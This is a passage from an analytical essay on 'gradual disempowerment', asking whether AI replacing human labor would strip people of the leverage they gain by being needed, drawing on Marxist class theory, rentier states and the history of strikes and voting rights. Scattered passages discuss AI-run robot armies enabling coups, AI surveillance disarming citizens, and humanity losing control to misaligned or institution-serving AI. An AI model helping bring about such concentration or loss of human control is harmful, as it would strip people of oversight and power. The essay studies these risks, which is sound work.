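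Such refusals combined against a coup in Germany in March 1920. Right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut off the city's transport, power and water. Kapp gave up after four days. Duvenaud points out that persuading soldiers may be the hardest part of a coup today, but whoever controlled the software of a robot army could skip that step.

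Consumers also have power because their spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product in the United States, but most would lose much of that power along with their wages.

Culture fits the older argument less well. Kulveit and colleagues describe customs and beliefs as spreading from person to person, so a culture that badly harms its people tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex (although a crusade and the Inquisition did much to destroy them). If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, a harmful culture could outlast the people it harmed. In this account, a harmful culture disappears because its people die out, rather than because they refuse to cooperate, as strikers do. Culture therefore extends the older argument's idea that institutions need people, but not its idea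 that this need gives people leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave organizing out of their argument about gradual disempowerment. They list strikes and boycotts among the ways people steer the economy, expect unions to lose leverage, and mention revolution as a last resort. But they consider the unplanned influence people have through their purchases and jobs more significant, and their account of how people gained influence mentions few movements that fought for it.

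This matters because refusal often works only when many people refuse together. A lone taxpayer who refuses to pay gets a fine. When the British government introduced a poll tax in 1989 and 1990, millions of people did not pay, local groups organized much of the resistance, and in 1991 the government announced that it would abolish the tax. The state needs revenue in both cases, but it can punish one person more easily than millions. If organization matters this much, people who stop acting together could lose their leverage even while institutions still need them.

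### States that live on oil

Governments with large oil revenues come closest to a test of the claim that institutions serve people because they need them, since these governments already need their citizens' taxes less. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the "rents" they collect from a natural resource.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East, even after he allowed for differences in income. He found signs that their governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce the pressure for democracy, and that they spent more on their security forces.

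In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such comparisons can mislead. A country may be undemocratic for reasons that predate its reliance on oil, and a dictatorship that stifles other industries will come to rely on oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its reliance on oil and minerals grew. In general they did not, and some of the results linked greater reliance to more democracy.

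Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating this long period as a whole obscured a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely in the later decades.

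Their division of the period suits the dependence claim, which concerns a government's income rather than its underground resources. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, mostly about dictatorships that lasted longer than they otherwise would have. That evidence does not settle whether an established democracy decays when it stops needing its citizens' taxes. Mitchell's history of coal and oil also offers a competing explanation, that oil weakened democracy partly because fewer workers were in a position to stop production.

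Norway is a hard case for the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. It found oil after more than sixty years as a stable, independent democracy, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can prevent this damage but that few countries have them.

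They contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where almost three quarters of people live in extreme poverty despite enormous mineral deposits. Yet by their own figures, oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and mining about a third of Congo's. Congo's wars and long history of authoritarian rule therefore probably explain more of the difference in how the two states treat their citizens than resource dependence does. But Norway still needs most of its adults to work, and no country with institutions like Norway's has yet been able to do without its people's labor.

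Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend on their people when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

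Oman's ruler provided public services to people whose taxes he hardly needed but whom he had reason to fear. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could later withdraw such services, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove the threat people pose. That may be right, but people would then be losing their ability to threaten a ruler, which is a different loss from the end of work.

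In the richest Gulf states, the people the economy needs most are often not the best treated. Migrants do nearly all the private-sector work in Qatar, while many citizens hold well-paid government jobs and receive generous benefits. For decades, the law tied a migrant's right to stay to a single employer, and migrants could not legally strike or form unions. Like Domar's serfs, they were needed but had little ability to refuse. Duvenaud describes a similar privileged class in Saudi Arabia, where relatives of the many princes hold undemanding jobs they can lose if they cause trouble.

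### Why elites extended the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain democracy as a response to the threat of revolution. In their model, the poor majority can organize a revolt only at certain moments. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the majority knows that the elite may break the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it gives the majority power over future taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson support the model with the histories of several European countries. In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

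Case histories make it hard to rule out other causes, such as changing beliefs about rights. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory more widely in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014). They used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure the threat to each government, since a country's own policies are unlikely to cause a revolt abroad. They found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote when such events occurred nearby.

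People can threaten revolution even if nobody needs their labor, because they can still storm a palace. In some countries, though, workers combined this threat with the power to withhold their labor. In April 1893, Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament accepted universal male suffrage, with extra votes for some men who had property or education.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports the third premise of the dependence claim but counts against the fourth. They assume that the vote can outlast the threat that produced it. If rights lost their force as soon as people stopped being a threat, the vote would have been no more credible than a promise to share the elite's wealth, and nobody would have called off a revolution for it. People who become unnecessary might therefore keep more influence than Kulveit and colleagues expect. We can't tell how much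 more from the nineteenth century, because the new voters were still needed as workers and potential soldiers.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied income and inheritance taxes in 20 countries over about two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies for the world wars increased their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. Extending the vote had little effect by itself.

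They explain this pattern by a fairness argument that parties of the left made: if the state conscripted ordinary men while owners of capital stayed at home and profited from the war, it should "conscript" wealth as well. The parties won over others who had resisted such taxes in peacetime. This account fits the dependence claim, since soldiers' service gave the parties a strong argument. It also includes the organized politics that Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave out, since political action was still needed to pass the taxes.

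Weapons changed whom states needed long before the world wars. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could use bronze weapons, and power became centralized. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could centralize power as bronze did.

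Some rich countries have already given up mass armies, and their experience only partly supports the dependence claim. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Top tax rates later fell in both countries, which fits Scheve and Stasavage's theory, but public spending on pensions and health care kept growing as a share of the economy. A defender of the claim can answer that these states still needed workers and taxpayers. That is plausible, but nobody can test it while these states still depend on both.

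### What governments wanted from schools

Kulveit and colleagues use mass schooling as an example of the claim. They describe universal public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, among other works.

Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary education after civil wars. She also studied Chile, where the government defeated a rebellion in 1859 and then expanded primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. She concludes that the government built the schools to teach obedience and respect for authority, not as a concession.

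Her study only partly supports the point Kulveit and colleagues cite it for. The Chilean government did depend on its people, because it could not easily rule provinces that kept rebelling. But it responded by trying to make people there more obedient rather than giving them what they had fought for. The children may still have gained from learning to read. The study is better evidence that states need compliance than that this need makes them serve people.

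Another of Paglayan's studies, *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), weakens the idea that schools and political rights arrived together. Using records from 109 countries over nearly 200 years, she found that democratization on average had little effect on access to primary school. In most cases, a majority of children already had access under undemocratic governments.

Duvenaud gives a more flattering account, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In it, Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were becoming more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants. The elites did not want a more capable population but had to accept one to compete. Both this account and Paglayan's could be true, since an army needs soldiers who are capable and obedient. In neither account did ordinary people get schools by withholding their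 cooperation.

### People whose labor nobody needs

Pensioners and many severely disabled people do little paid work, and governments do not draft them. Yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich countries, which is odd if states serve only the people they need.

Part of the reason states pay pensions is that workers expect to grow old, and many have parents they would otherwise have to support. A pension therefore also benefits people the state needs now. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced old-age insurance in 1889 partly to draw workers away from socialism. After the Civil War, the United States paid pensions to disabled Union veterans for their past service.

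Such explanations make the dependence claim harder to refute. If every benefit for someone institutions don't need is explained as a benefit for a worker's parent or future self, no welfare state could count as evidence against the claim. So it helps to look for gains that have less to do with labor.

In April 1977, more than 100 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for over three weeks. They wanted the government to enforce a law against disability discrimination in programs with federal funding, and the government signed the rules needed to enforce it while they were still inside. The protesters were not withholding labor that anyone needed, but they had organized, they could embarrass an elected government, and they had allies, including the Black Panther Party, which brought them meals.

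People whose work is not needed can evidently win a good deal when they have votes, organization and sympathetic allies, and some of that ability might survive AI. But the pensioners and protesters lived among many people whose work was still in demand, who paid the taxes and often took their side. If nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position, few people with leverage would be left to support the rest.

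### A sudden break or a longer trend

Duvenaud thinks the decisive change comes when people become redundant. He thinks they have never had much control over their civilization, and that this was tolerable because every system of government needed them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into other jobs, but AI could compete with them in nearly every kind of thinking.

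Commenters on a discussion forum about AI risk disagreed about how new the problem is. A skeptic argued that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already cannot reliably make a company turn off a data center, because legal protections and procedures prevent it, and that AI might not be adding much because wealth and power were concentrated before it. A more sympathetic commenter, in contrast to Duvenaud, joined what they called the "continuation" camp. They argued that technologies for processing information and modeling people were already helping to turn money into influence, with algorithmic trading and marketing as possible examples. The skeptic replied that this trend was at most a couple of decades old.

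Another participant doubted the data center example, arguing that if a large enough majority cared strongly, its representatives in Congress could probably pass a law. The participant conceded that this might fail if the majority left out powerful people, but saw that as a sign of unequal power among humans rather than of humanity's disempowerment. The skeptic replied that the worry that most people had already lost control remained.

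The data center example is about whether people can get a particular order carried out. Duvenaud already concedes that they have little of this kind of control. He claims that a government or company is worse off if it neglects people it needs. Citizens who can't close a data center by voting may still matter to its owners as electricians or customers. The skeptic fairly objects that the word "disempowerment" suggests people had more power to begin with than they did, but that doesn't refute Duvenaud's claim about dependence.

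For most people, continuation is probably the better description. The workers in the strike example lost leverage before any of them lost a job, and governments could likewise become less responsive long before they could do without their citizens. Duvenaud believes that Canada ended its COVID-19 lockdowns sooner than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people to go out and work. The more of that work AI took over, the weaker the pressure to lift such restrictions would be. But this is an anecdote, and voters' impatience could explain the end of the lockdowns equally well.

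Some people could still lose their leverage abruptly. The few who maintain the machines, for instance, might first gain leverage for a while, as the remaining workers did in one version of the strike example.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, saw a tension in his account, because people without jobs would have more time for politics than ever and AI could help them organize. Duvenaud replied that governments would restrict protest for this reason, since a state that can tolerate protest while most people have jobs might collapse if 30 or 40 percent of the population had time to agitate. He also expects countries that let their citizens participate to fall behind their rivals. Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be so fierce. Duvenaud himself mentioned a model, submitted to a conference he helped organize, in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare.

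### The case for the extension reading

A striking miner, a clerk who leaks an order and a soldier who will not fire on a crowd all have power because someone needs their cooperation and they can refuse it. Replacing them with machines that do the work as ordered takes this power away. On the view that gradual disempowerment extends the critique of capitalism, the labor movement understood this first because employers were the first to have such machines.

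Duvenaud's fears fit this reading well. He denies that the question is "AIs versus humans", and would rather live under a machine government that needed him than a human one that did not. The disempowerment argument also adds a useful point to the critique of capitalism: a state that taxes wages and drafts workers has its own reasons to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever their employers want. Unions that think only about their members' employers may therefore underestimate how much leverage they are about to lose.

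The reading depends most on premise 2, that people gained from being needed because they could refuse. The general strikes in Belgium and Berlin support this premise, but the schools in Chile and Prussia do not. If governments educated and freed people mainly because it made their countries richer and their armies stronger, then people had less power than the labor movement believed. In that case, AI would make people less useful, but it would not take away leverage they had used to win education and freedom.

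## Exploitation and exclusion: what changes when the powerful no longer need people

Suppose a landlord seizes the common land where peasants graze their animals and shuts the peasants out. He gains at their expense but has no further use for them. If he then hires some of them as farm laborers, he depends on their work as well as on their exclusion from the land. Wright uses these two cases in *From Stratification to Class Analysis (and back again?)* to distinguish exclusion from exploitation. AI makes it possible for the landlord to then replace the laborers with machines. They would lose their wages without getting the land back.

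### Three conditions for exploitation

Wright, in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, argues that one group exploits another when three conditions hold:

1. Inverse interdependent welfare: the exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
2. Exclusion: this happens because the exploited lack access to certain productive resources, such as land or factories.
3. Appropriation: exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them take the fruits of the excluded people's labor.

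Wright calls a relation nonexploitative economic oppression when one group gains by excluding another but takes none of its labor, as with the peasants shut out of the pasture. His definition of exploitation requires only that owners end up with things that other people worked to make, so it does not depend on the labor theory of value, the doctrine that the labor needed to make goods determines their value.

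Wright argues that exploiters need some cooperation from the people they exploit, because "human beings are conscious agents, not robots" and always keep some control over how hard they work. Supervision and punishment can get more effort out of them, but both cost money. In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, he adds that force alone often works badly, so exploiters also try to win consent, for instance with promotion ladders that make employees loyal to the firm. This requires taking some account of what the exploited want. Where the powerful do not need a group's effort, he expects them to direct their justifications at their own side, to ease its conscience.

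Wright's main historical example is European settlement in North America and southern Africa. In both places settlers took land from indigenous people. In southern Africa they also relied on indigenous people as farm laborers and later as miners. In North America they generally did not, so they could respond to resistance with genocide. Wright cites the American saying that the only good Indian is a dead Indian. An employer might want his workers to be obedient, but he needs them alive because he depends on their labor.

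The sociologist Aage Sørensen doubted that appropriation added anything to the theory, because settlers and Native Americans plainly had opposed interests without appropriation. Wright agreed that their interests were opposed but replied that conflict develops differently when one side needs the other.

The history of the Great Lakes region supports him, because the need for Native people changed there. French and British traders relied on Native hunters for furs, and their governments relied on Native allies in war, so both negotiated with Native peoples and gave them gifts. After the War of 1812, the British stopped looking for allies there and the fur trade declined. Within a few decades, the United States had pushed many of these peoples off their land.

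But needing people's labor did not always stop exploiters from killing them. In 1904, the Herero rose against German rule in what is now Namibia. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed exterminating them, partly because the settlers needed their labor. General Lothar von Trotha took command of the war and ordered their extermination anyway, and most of the Herero died.

### Who would be missed

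Wright wrote in 1994 that in nonexploitative oppression "the oppressors would be happy if the oppressed simply disappeared" (quoted in Peschanski 2012, *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*). His remark suggests a test that also works for other groups: would the people who control land, workplaces and machines be worse off if this group vanished? The test covers only material need, and many people would be missed for other reasons.

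An employer can easily replace one factory worker, but production would stop if all of them vanished. This is why associational power, the power workers gain by organizing together, matters.

A person who has been unemployed for a few months produces nothing for an employer, so on Wright's definition no employer is exploiting her. But employers would miss people like her, because they make up the reserve army that keeps wages down. Peschanski uses this point to argue that Wright was too quick to treat people outside exploitation as superfluous. (Employed workers would give the opposite answer to the test. Wright points out that low-paid workers would probably gain if the unemployed moved away.)

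Marx called people whom employers do not currently need the surplus population, and he divided them by how close they were to being hired. Some were between jobs, some were rural people about to move into industry, and some lived on irregular work. He placed paupers, including orphans and people injured by machinery, below these groups. In Peschanski's reading, capitalists had no use for the paupers even as a threat.

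The unemployed get little power from being useful in this way, because they help employers simply by being available. They can withhold that help only by refusing to replace strikers. In Toledo, Ohio, in 1934, a league of unemployed people joined the picket lines at the Auto-Lite car parts factory, and the strikers won recognition for their union.

The people driven off their land fail the test. The settlers would have found life easier on an empty continent.

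After full automation, when machines do all the work that anyone would pay for, ordinary citizens fail this test too. For example, a country of 100 people might have machines that produce 1,000 units of goods a year. Ten people own all the machines and pay a tax of 200 units to support the other 90, which leaves the owners with 800. If the 90 vanished, the owners would have the full 1,000.

The owners as a group do not need the 90 as customers, because the 90 buy goods with money that the government has taken from the owners. One shop might lose sales without them, but the owners together are only getting their own money back in exchange for their goods.

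Suppose one of the 90 owns a few shares that pay 5 a year. If she vanished and her shares passed to the large owners, they would gain 5. They need her no more than they need her neighbors. But she has a legal claim to her dividend, and the large owners could not take it openly without weakening the property law that protects them from one another. That makes her safer than a neighbor whose income depends on next year's budget. The large owners could still reduce her share quietly, by issuing new shares to themselves or by paying out the profits as fees to companies they own.

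| Group | Would the powerful be worse off if it vanished? | Do they take its labor? | What the group still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Yes, they would lose output | Yes | Work it can withhold |
| People unemployed for a few months | Yes, wages would rise | No | The choice not to replace strikers |
| A people driven off its land | No, they would hold the land more securely | No | The ability to fight |
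| Citizens after full automation | No, they would pay less tax | No | Votes, while votes count |
| Small shareholders after full automation | No, they could take over the shares | No | A legal claim to income |

If a group fails the test, the powerful have no material interest in keeping it alive and content, though they may still treat it well for other reasons.

### Leaving with nothing and leaving with a share

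In the vanishing test, people leave with nothing, but the economist John Roemer imagined a group leaving with an equal share of society's productive assets. On his definition, capitalists exploit a group if leaving this way would make the group better off and everyone else worse off.

In the country of 100 people, the 90 would take nine tenths of the machines with them. Their income would rise from 200 to 900, and the owners' income would fall from 800 to 100. By Roemer's definition, the owners are exploiting people who do no work. Wright (1984) adopted much of Roemer's theory but observed that this comparison establishes only economic oppression, because it doesn't depend on anyone's effort.

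Whether exploitation ends with wage labor therefore depends partly on the definition. Roemer's definition covers what the 90 would gain from redistribution. Wright's is more useful for thinking about gradual disempowerment because it also covers the bargaining power they have lost. As workers, they could have stopped production until they got a larger share, but they can't do that as citizens living on a public payment.

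### A loss that a Marxist had already described

In his 1994 book *Interrogating Inequality*, Wright applied this reasoning to Americans in poor city neighborhoods who could rarely find work. He argued that the wealthy would gain materially if these people disappeared, and that the alternative was prisons and cordoned-off districts. These residents had no labor to withhold, so their main remaining power was to disrupt consumption, chiefly through crime.

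That is the loss Kulveit and colleagues fear, described three decades earlier for one part of the population. Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed is close to Wright's point that exploitation constrains the exploiter. The Marxist tradition can already explain why redundancy is dangerous, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence that gradual disempowerment extends the critique of capitalism.

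Wright's nonexploitative oppression requires a group that gains by excluding another. If the owners of AI kept control of it, his category would fit the other citizens' situation well. If the owners eventually lost control too, no group of people would gain from the exclusion, so the relation would be neither exploitation nor oppression in his sense. Wright's theory could easily be extended from employers who need workers to states that need soldiers and taxpayers, but it would be much harder to extend to a harm that benefits no human.

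### Whether capital needs workers

Some Marxists doubt that capitalism could reach full automation. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, sets out the theory behind this doubt. According to Marx, only living labor, the work people are doing now, adds new value to goods. Surplus value is the part of this new value that the employer keeps after paying wages. A machine that costs $100 and makes 1,000 items passes on 10 cents of its cost to each item and adds no new value. If profit comes from surplus value, employers who replace all their workers remove the source of their profit.

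Marx expected automation to lower the rate of profit long before it replaced every worker. His rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on machines and materials, and *v* is spending on wages. If *c* is 100, *v* is 40 and *s* is 60, the rate is 60/140, or about 43 percent. If automation then raises *c* to 300 and reduces *v* to 20 and *s* to 30, the rate falls to about 9 percent. Lower wages can't restore the original rate, because the workers now add only 50 of new value. Even if they worked for nothing, the rate would be 50/300, or about 17 percent.

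The calculation changes if machines get cheaper, as they should when less labor goes into making them. If *c* fell to 50 while *v* stayed at 20 and *s* at 30, the rate would be back at 43 percent. If no labor were used anywhere in the economy, even to make machines, *s*, *c* and *v* would all be zero, and the rate of profit would be undefined rather than zero. Labor time would no longer be a useful measure, and owners could still be getting richer.

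Liu also gives a practical reason to expect employers to keep hiring. Displaced workers have to eat, so they accept low wages, which makes robots less attractive. On this basis, he reads Marx as predicting that mass technological unemployment is unlikely under capitalism, and he thinks this has been correct so far. He contrasts Marx with the English economist David Ricardo, who first believed that machinery would benefit every class but later decided that workers were right to fear it. Ricardo thought profits could grow while total wages shrank. Displaced workers might find work as servants to the rich or in wars, but he saw no guarantee of it.

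Ricardo's view seems safer to rely on than Liu's under full automation, because wages cannot fall below what workers need to live. If a worker needs 20 a day for food and shelter and a machine does the same job for 5, the worker cannot live on a wage low enough to compete. Liu's argument holds only while the machine costs more than the worker's subsistence.

### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx himself imagined an economy that needed almost no labor, in a passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines". It appears in the *Grundrisse* (English translation 1973), a set of notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858.

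Marx begins from capitalism's use of labor time as the measure of wealth. He argues that as industry develops, output depends less on how long people work and more on science and the power of the machines they set in motion. Workers come to supervise production rather than carry it out. Once direct labor is no longer the main source of wealth, "labour time ceases and must cease to be its measure". Exchange value (what goods trade for) then stops being a sensible measure of use value (what they are good for). Employers keep reducing the labor they need while still measuring wealth by labor, and Marx thought this contradiction would bring down production based on exchange value.

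An automated bakery might bake 10,000 loaves with one hour of human labor. The loaves would feed as many people as before, so their use value would not change, but in Marx's account they would contain almost no labor to justify a price. Marx hoped that people would respond by claiming the free time that machines made possible. Producing wealth for all would no longer require the surplus labor of the many.

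The passage has encouraged socialists who hope that automation will lead beyond capitalism. But even if labor time must stop being the measure of wealth, the bakery's owners could still bake only for themselves and their guards. Marx expected workers to take over the surplus, and in 1858 they had the power to stop the machines. Full automation would remove that power along with the need for their labor.

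Scholars also disagree about how much to rely on the passage. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the text, argues that its main theme is fixed capital, meaning machinery and other lasting equipment, and that this emphasis led Marx to treat labor and value too narrowly. On that reading, the Fragment is atypical of his thought. It is better used as a thought experiment than as Marx's settled forecast.

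### Capital without humans, and machines as workers

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff gave a darker Marxist account. They thought that writers on the left who stress the hidden human labor behind AI, such as Astra Taylor, underestimated the technology, and that those who looked forward to automated luxury, such as Aaron Bastani, were too confident that people could detach AI from capitalism. They expected AI to become part of the basic equipment of the whole economy, as railways once did, and saw its development as an attempt to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".

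Dyer-Witheford and colleagues' book takes seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people in all kinds of intellectual work. Khreiche's 2020 review of the book placed such systems in a "largely fictional realm", a description that has dated quickly. If they arrived, the book suggests, humanity might become "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". Firms would go on investing, trading and competing without people. Humans would then be a surplus population that firms no longer needed even as a reserve of labour.

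Value theory seems to rule this out, unless machines could themselves do the work that creates value. They would then be proletarians, Marx's term for wage workers without property. Marx distinguished human labor from the work of animals by imagination, since even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, pictures a building before putting it up. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues question whether such creativity is only human, citing research on animals and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

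A machine would need more than creativity to be a proletarian. Marx's workers are free to sell their labor to any employer and have nothing else to live on. An AI system that a company owns cannot sell its labor to anyone. It would come closer to being a proletarian if the law let it sign contracts and it had to earn the money for its own chips and electricity. An employer could then pay it less than its work was worth, as employers do with people.

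Marxists can reject this possibility without denying that machines are intelligent, because they see value as a relation between people who depend on one another through exchange, not as something that intelligence puts into a product. Their best argument is that competition makes the profit from a machine temporary. Suppose a machine costs 4 a day to run, including its purchase price spread over its life, and makes goods each day that sell for 10. Rival firms will buy the same machine and produce more until the price of those goods falls to about 4 and the first owner's profit disappears.

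Workers are different because firms cannot manufacture more of them, and because unemployment keeps their wages from rising to match what they produce. That gap can therefore last for generations. Competition would still close the gap between a cleverer machine's cost and its output, as long as other firms could get one too, and software is easier to copy than almost anything else. The owner of a machine that works for free would also have little reason to make it an employee with rights.

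This is a good argument against counting machines as proletarians, but it does not show that their owners would stop profiting. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev pointed out around 1900 that profit could exist in an economy run entirely by machines. If 100 machines can replace those that wear out and build ten more in a year, their owners gain ten machines without anyone working. Land, energy and the best chip factories would also remain scarce, and their owners could charge for their use. Value theorists may reply that none of this income is surplus value and that such a society is not capitalist. They may be right about the terms, but the choice of terms would not make people without machines or land any less poor.

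If machines did become proletarians, neither reading would fit well. Wright argued that exploited people have power because they control their own effort, and he said robots lacked that control. A machine that could slow down or refuse to work would have that power. Labor would then keep its leverage, but the leverage would belong to the machines, and humans would be the surplus population. Marxist concepts would still describe the economy, which is consistent with the extension reading, but people would no longer be the workers in the conflict those concepts describe.

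### What survives the end of wage labor

Full automation would end exploitation in Wright's sense, which many critics of capitalism would once have called a victory. But Wright recalls a remark, usually attributed to the economist Joan Robinson, that the one thing worse for workers than being exploited is not being exploited.

Strikes would end too, and so would quieter refusals such as working slowly. Other kinds of withholding would weaken. Tenants who live on a public payment could still refuse to pay rent, but a landlord who does not need their money could evict them and leave the rooms empty.

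The complaints about ownership and exclusion would still apply, and might matter more. People without property can sell their labor as long as someone needs it. After that, nearly everything people get would depend on what they own or what the law entitles them to. Critics would say less about wages and hours and more about who may use the machines, which is one reason some of them favor public ownership.

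Domination would survive in a changed form. Wright locates it both in an owner's power to keep others away from a resource and in the supervision that gets work out of people. Automation would end the supervision, but someone who depends on the owners of machines for food, electricity and medical care would still be subject to their decisions, even if the owners had so far been generous. That person may be more exposed than an employee, who could at least threaten to quit.

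Marx put his hopes in the working class because it had both an interest in ending capitalism and the power to stop production. After wage labor ended, people without property would still have that interest, but they could no longer stop production by refusing to work and would need another source of power.

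## Who loses: all humans or most of them

Someone who owns a large part of the AI industry has little to fear from the end of wage labor. She never relied on wages, and her dividends grow as machines replace her companies' workers. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless describe gradual disempowerment as a danger to humanity, which includes her. If the danger doesn't extend to people like her, then some people are losing power to others, which critics of capitalism have long warned about.

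### Owners after the end of wages

Tom Davidson, who also studies how people might use AI to stage a coup, doubts that the danger reaches everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, he argues that the most convincing versions of its argument lead back to two dangers researchers already worry about: AI that is misaligned with what people want, or a small group of humans ending up with most of the power. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if AI were well aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than the other outcomes.

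His argument about the economy begins with the fact that income does not disappear along with wages. Companies that replace their workers still sell goods, and somebody receives the money. If AI systems earn no wages, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Those owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI invest for them.

If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects the wages to be low. A company can create more AI workers as fast as it can add chips, so competition among AI workers would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to people. A commenter on his post replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue toward their costs. Yet some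 companies do earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

An economy of ten people shows what his argument implies for everybody else. Each person earns 6 in wages, for a total of 60. Capital brings in another 40. One person, the owner, receives 36 of that, and the other nine share 4. Then AI takes over all the work. Wages fall to zero, total income doubles to 200, and everyone keeps the same fraction of the capital.

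| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 |
| The owner's income | 42 | 180 |
| Income of each of the other nine | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| The owner's share of all income | 42% | 90% |
| The human share of all income | 100% | 100% |

Average income has doubled, and all income still goes to humans. Human power, measured by the share of income that humans receive, has not fallen, even though nine of the ten people have lost about two-thirds of their income.

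Nobody took anything from the nine, who still own a tenth of the capital between them. Owning so little hardly mattered while most of their income came from work. The division of capital in the example resembles that of shares in the United States, where the richest tenth of households own close to 90 percent of the shares that households hold. Ownership of houses is less unequal.

Faster growth would help the nine. Since they receive a tenth of all income, the total would have to reach 580, nearly six times its original level, to restore their original income. They would then live as well as before but with 10 percent of all income instead of 58 percent, which is relative disempowerment. With less growth they would be poorer than before, and if an income of 2.2 does not pay for food and housing, their disempowerment is absolute.

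Davidson writes that the economics point strongly to a concentration of economic power among humans, and he finds the whole argument much more convincing as an account of how most people lose influence while a few keep it. He also thinks it adds to what researchers know about such concentration, because the few could let competition take its course instead of seizing power. He objects to the claim that all humans would lose influence, and on the question of who loses power, his objection favors the view that gradual disempowerment extends the critique of capitalism.

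### Culture and the state

Davidson expects wealth to protect the owners' influence over culture as well. AI may produce nearly everything people read and watch, but people with money will still choose what to pay for. People who are manipulated by AI content or addicted to it will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish.

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered in the same discussion that this argument treats people's preferences as fixed. Culture largely forms preferences, so whoever produces most of it also influences what customers want. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money. These accounts influence right-wing discussion in the United States and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that the AI systems producing culture would have human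 owners, which the example leaves out.

Kulveit is right that money does not protect a person from bad ideas. But a rich person who picks up ideas from strangers is still rich, and the strangers do not control his companies. To show that owners lose power through culture, Kulveit needs to show that they would adopt beliefs that make them give it away. Another commenter thought this had happened before, when the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. The commenter doubted that AI would repeat the pattern, because if witty writing becomes cheap, a group with 1 percent of the money could produce defenses of human control that are nearly as entertaining as the writing funded by the other 99 percent.

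The two disagree most about the state. Davidson points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If AI does what they ask, truthful AI advisers can warn them when they are about to lose everything through their rivalry. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power in these conditions.

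Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions to begin with. Centuries ago the British king had a large say in what tax collectors took and could spend the money. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but he can no longer do either. Kulveit expects governments to build AI that serves the government as an institution, so that the officials nominally in charge would only approve what it had already decided. The alternative, AI that obeys the president personally, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

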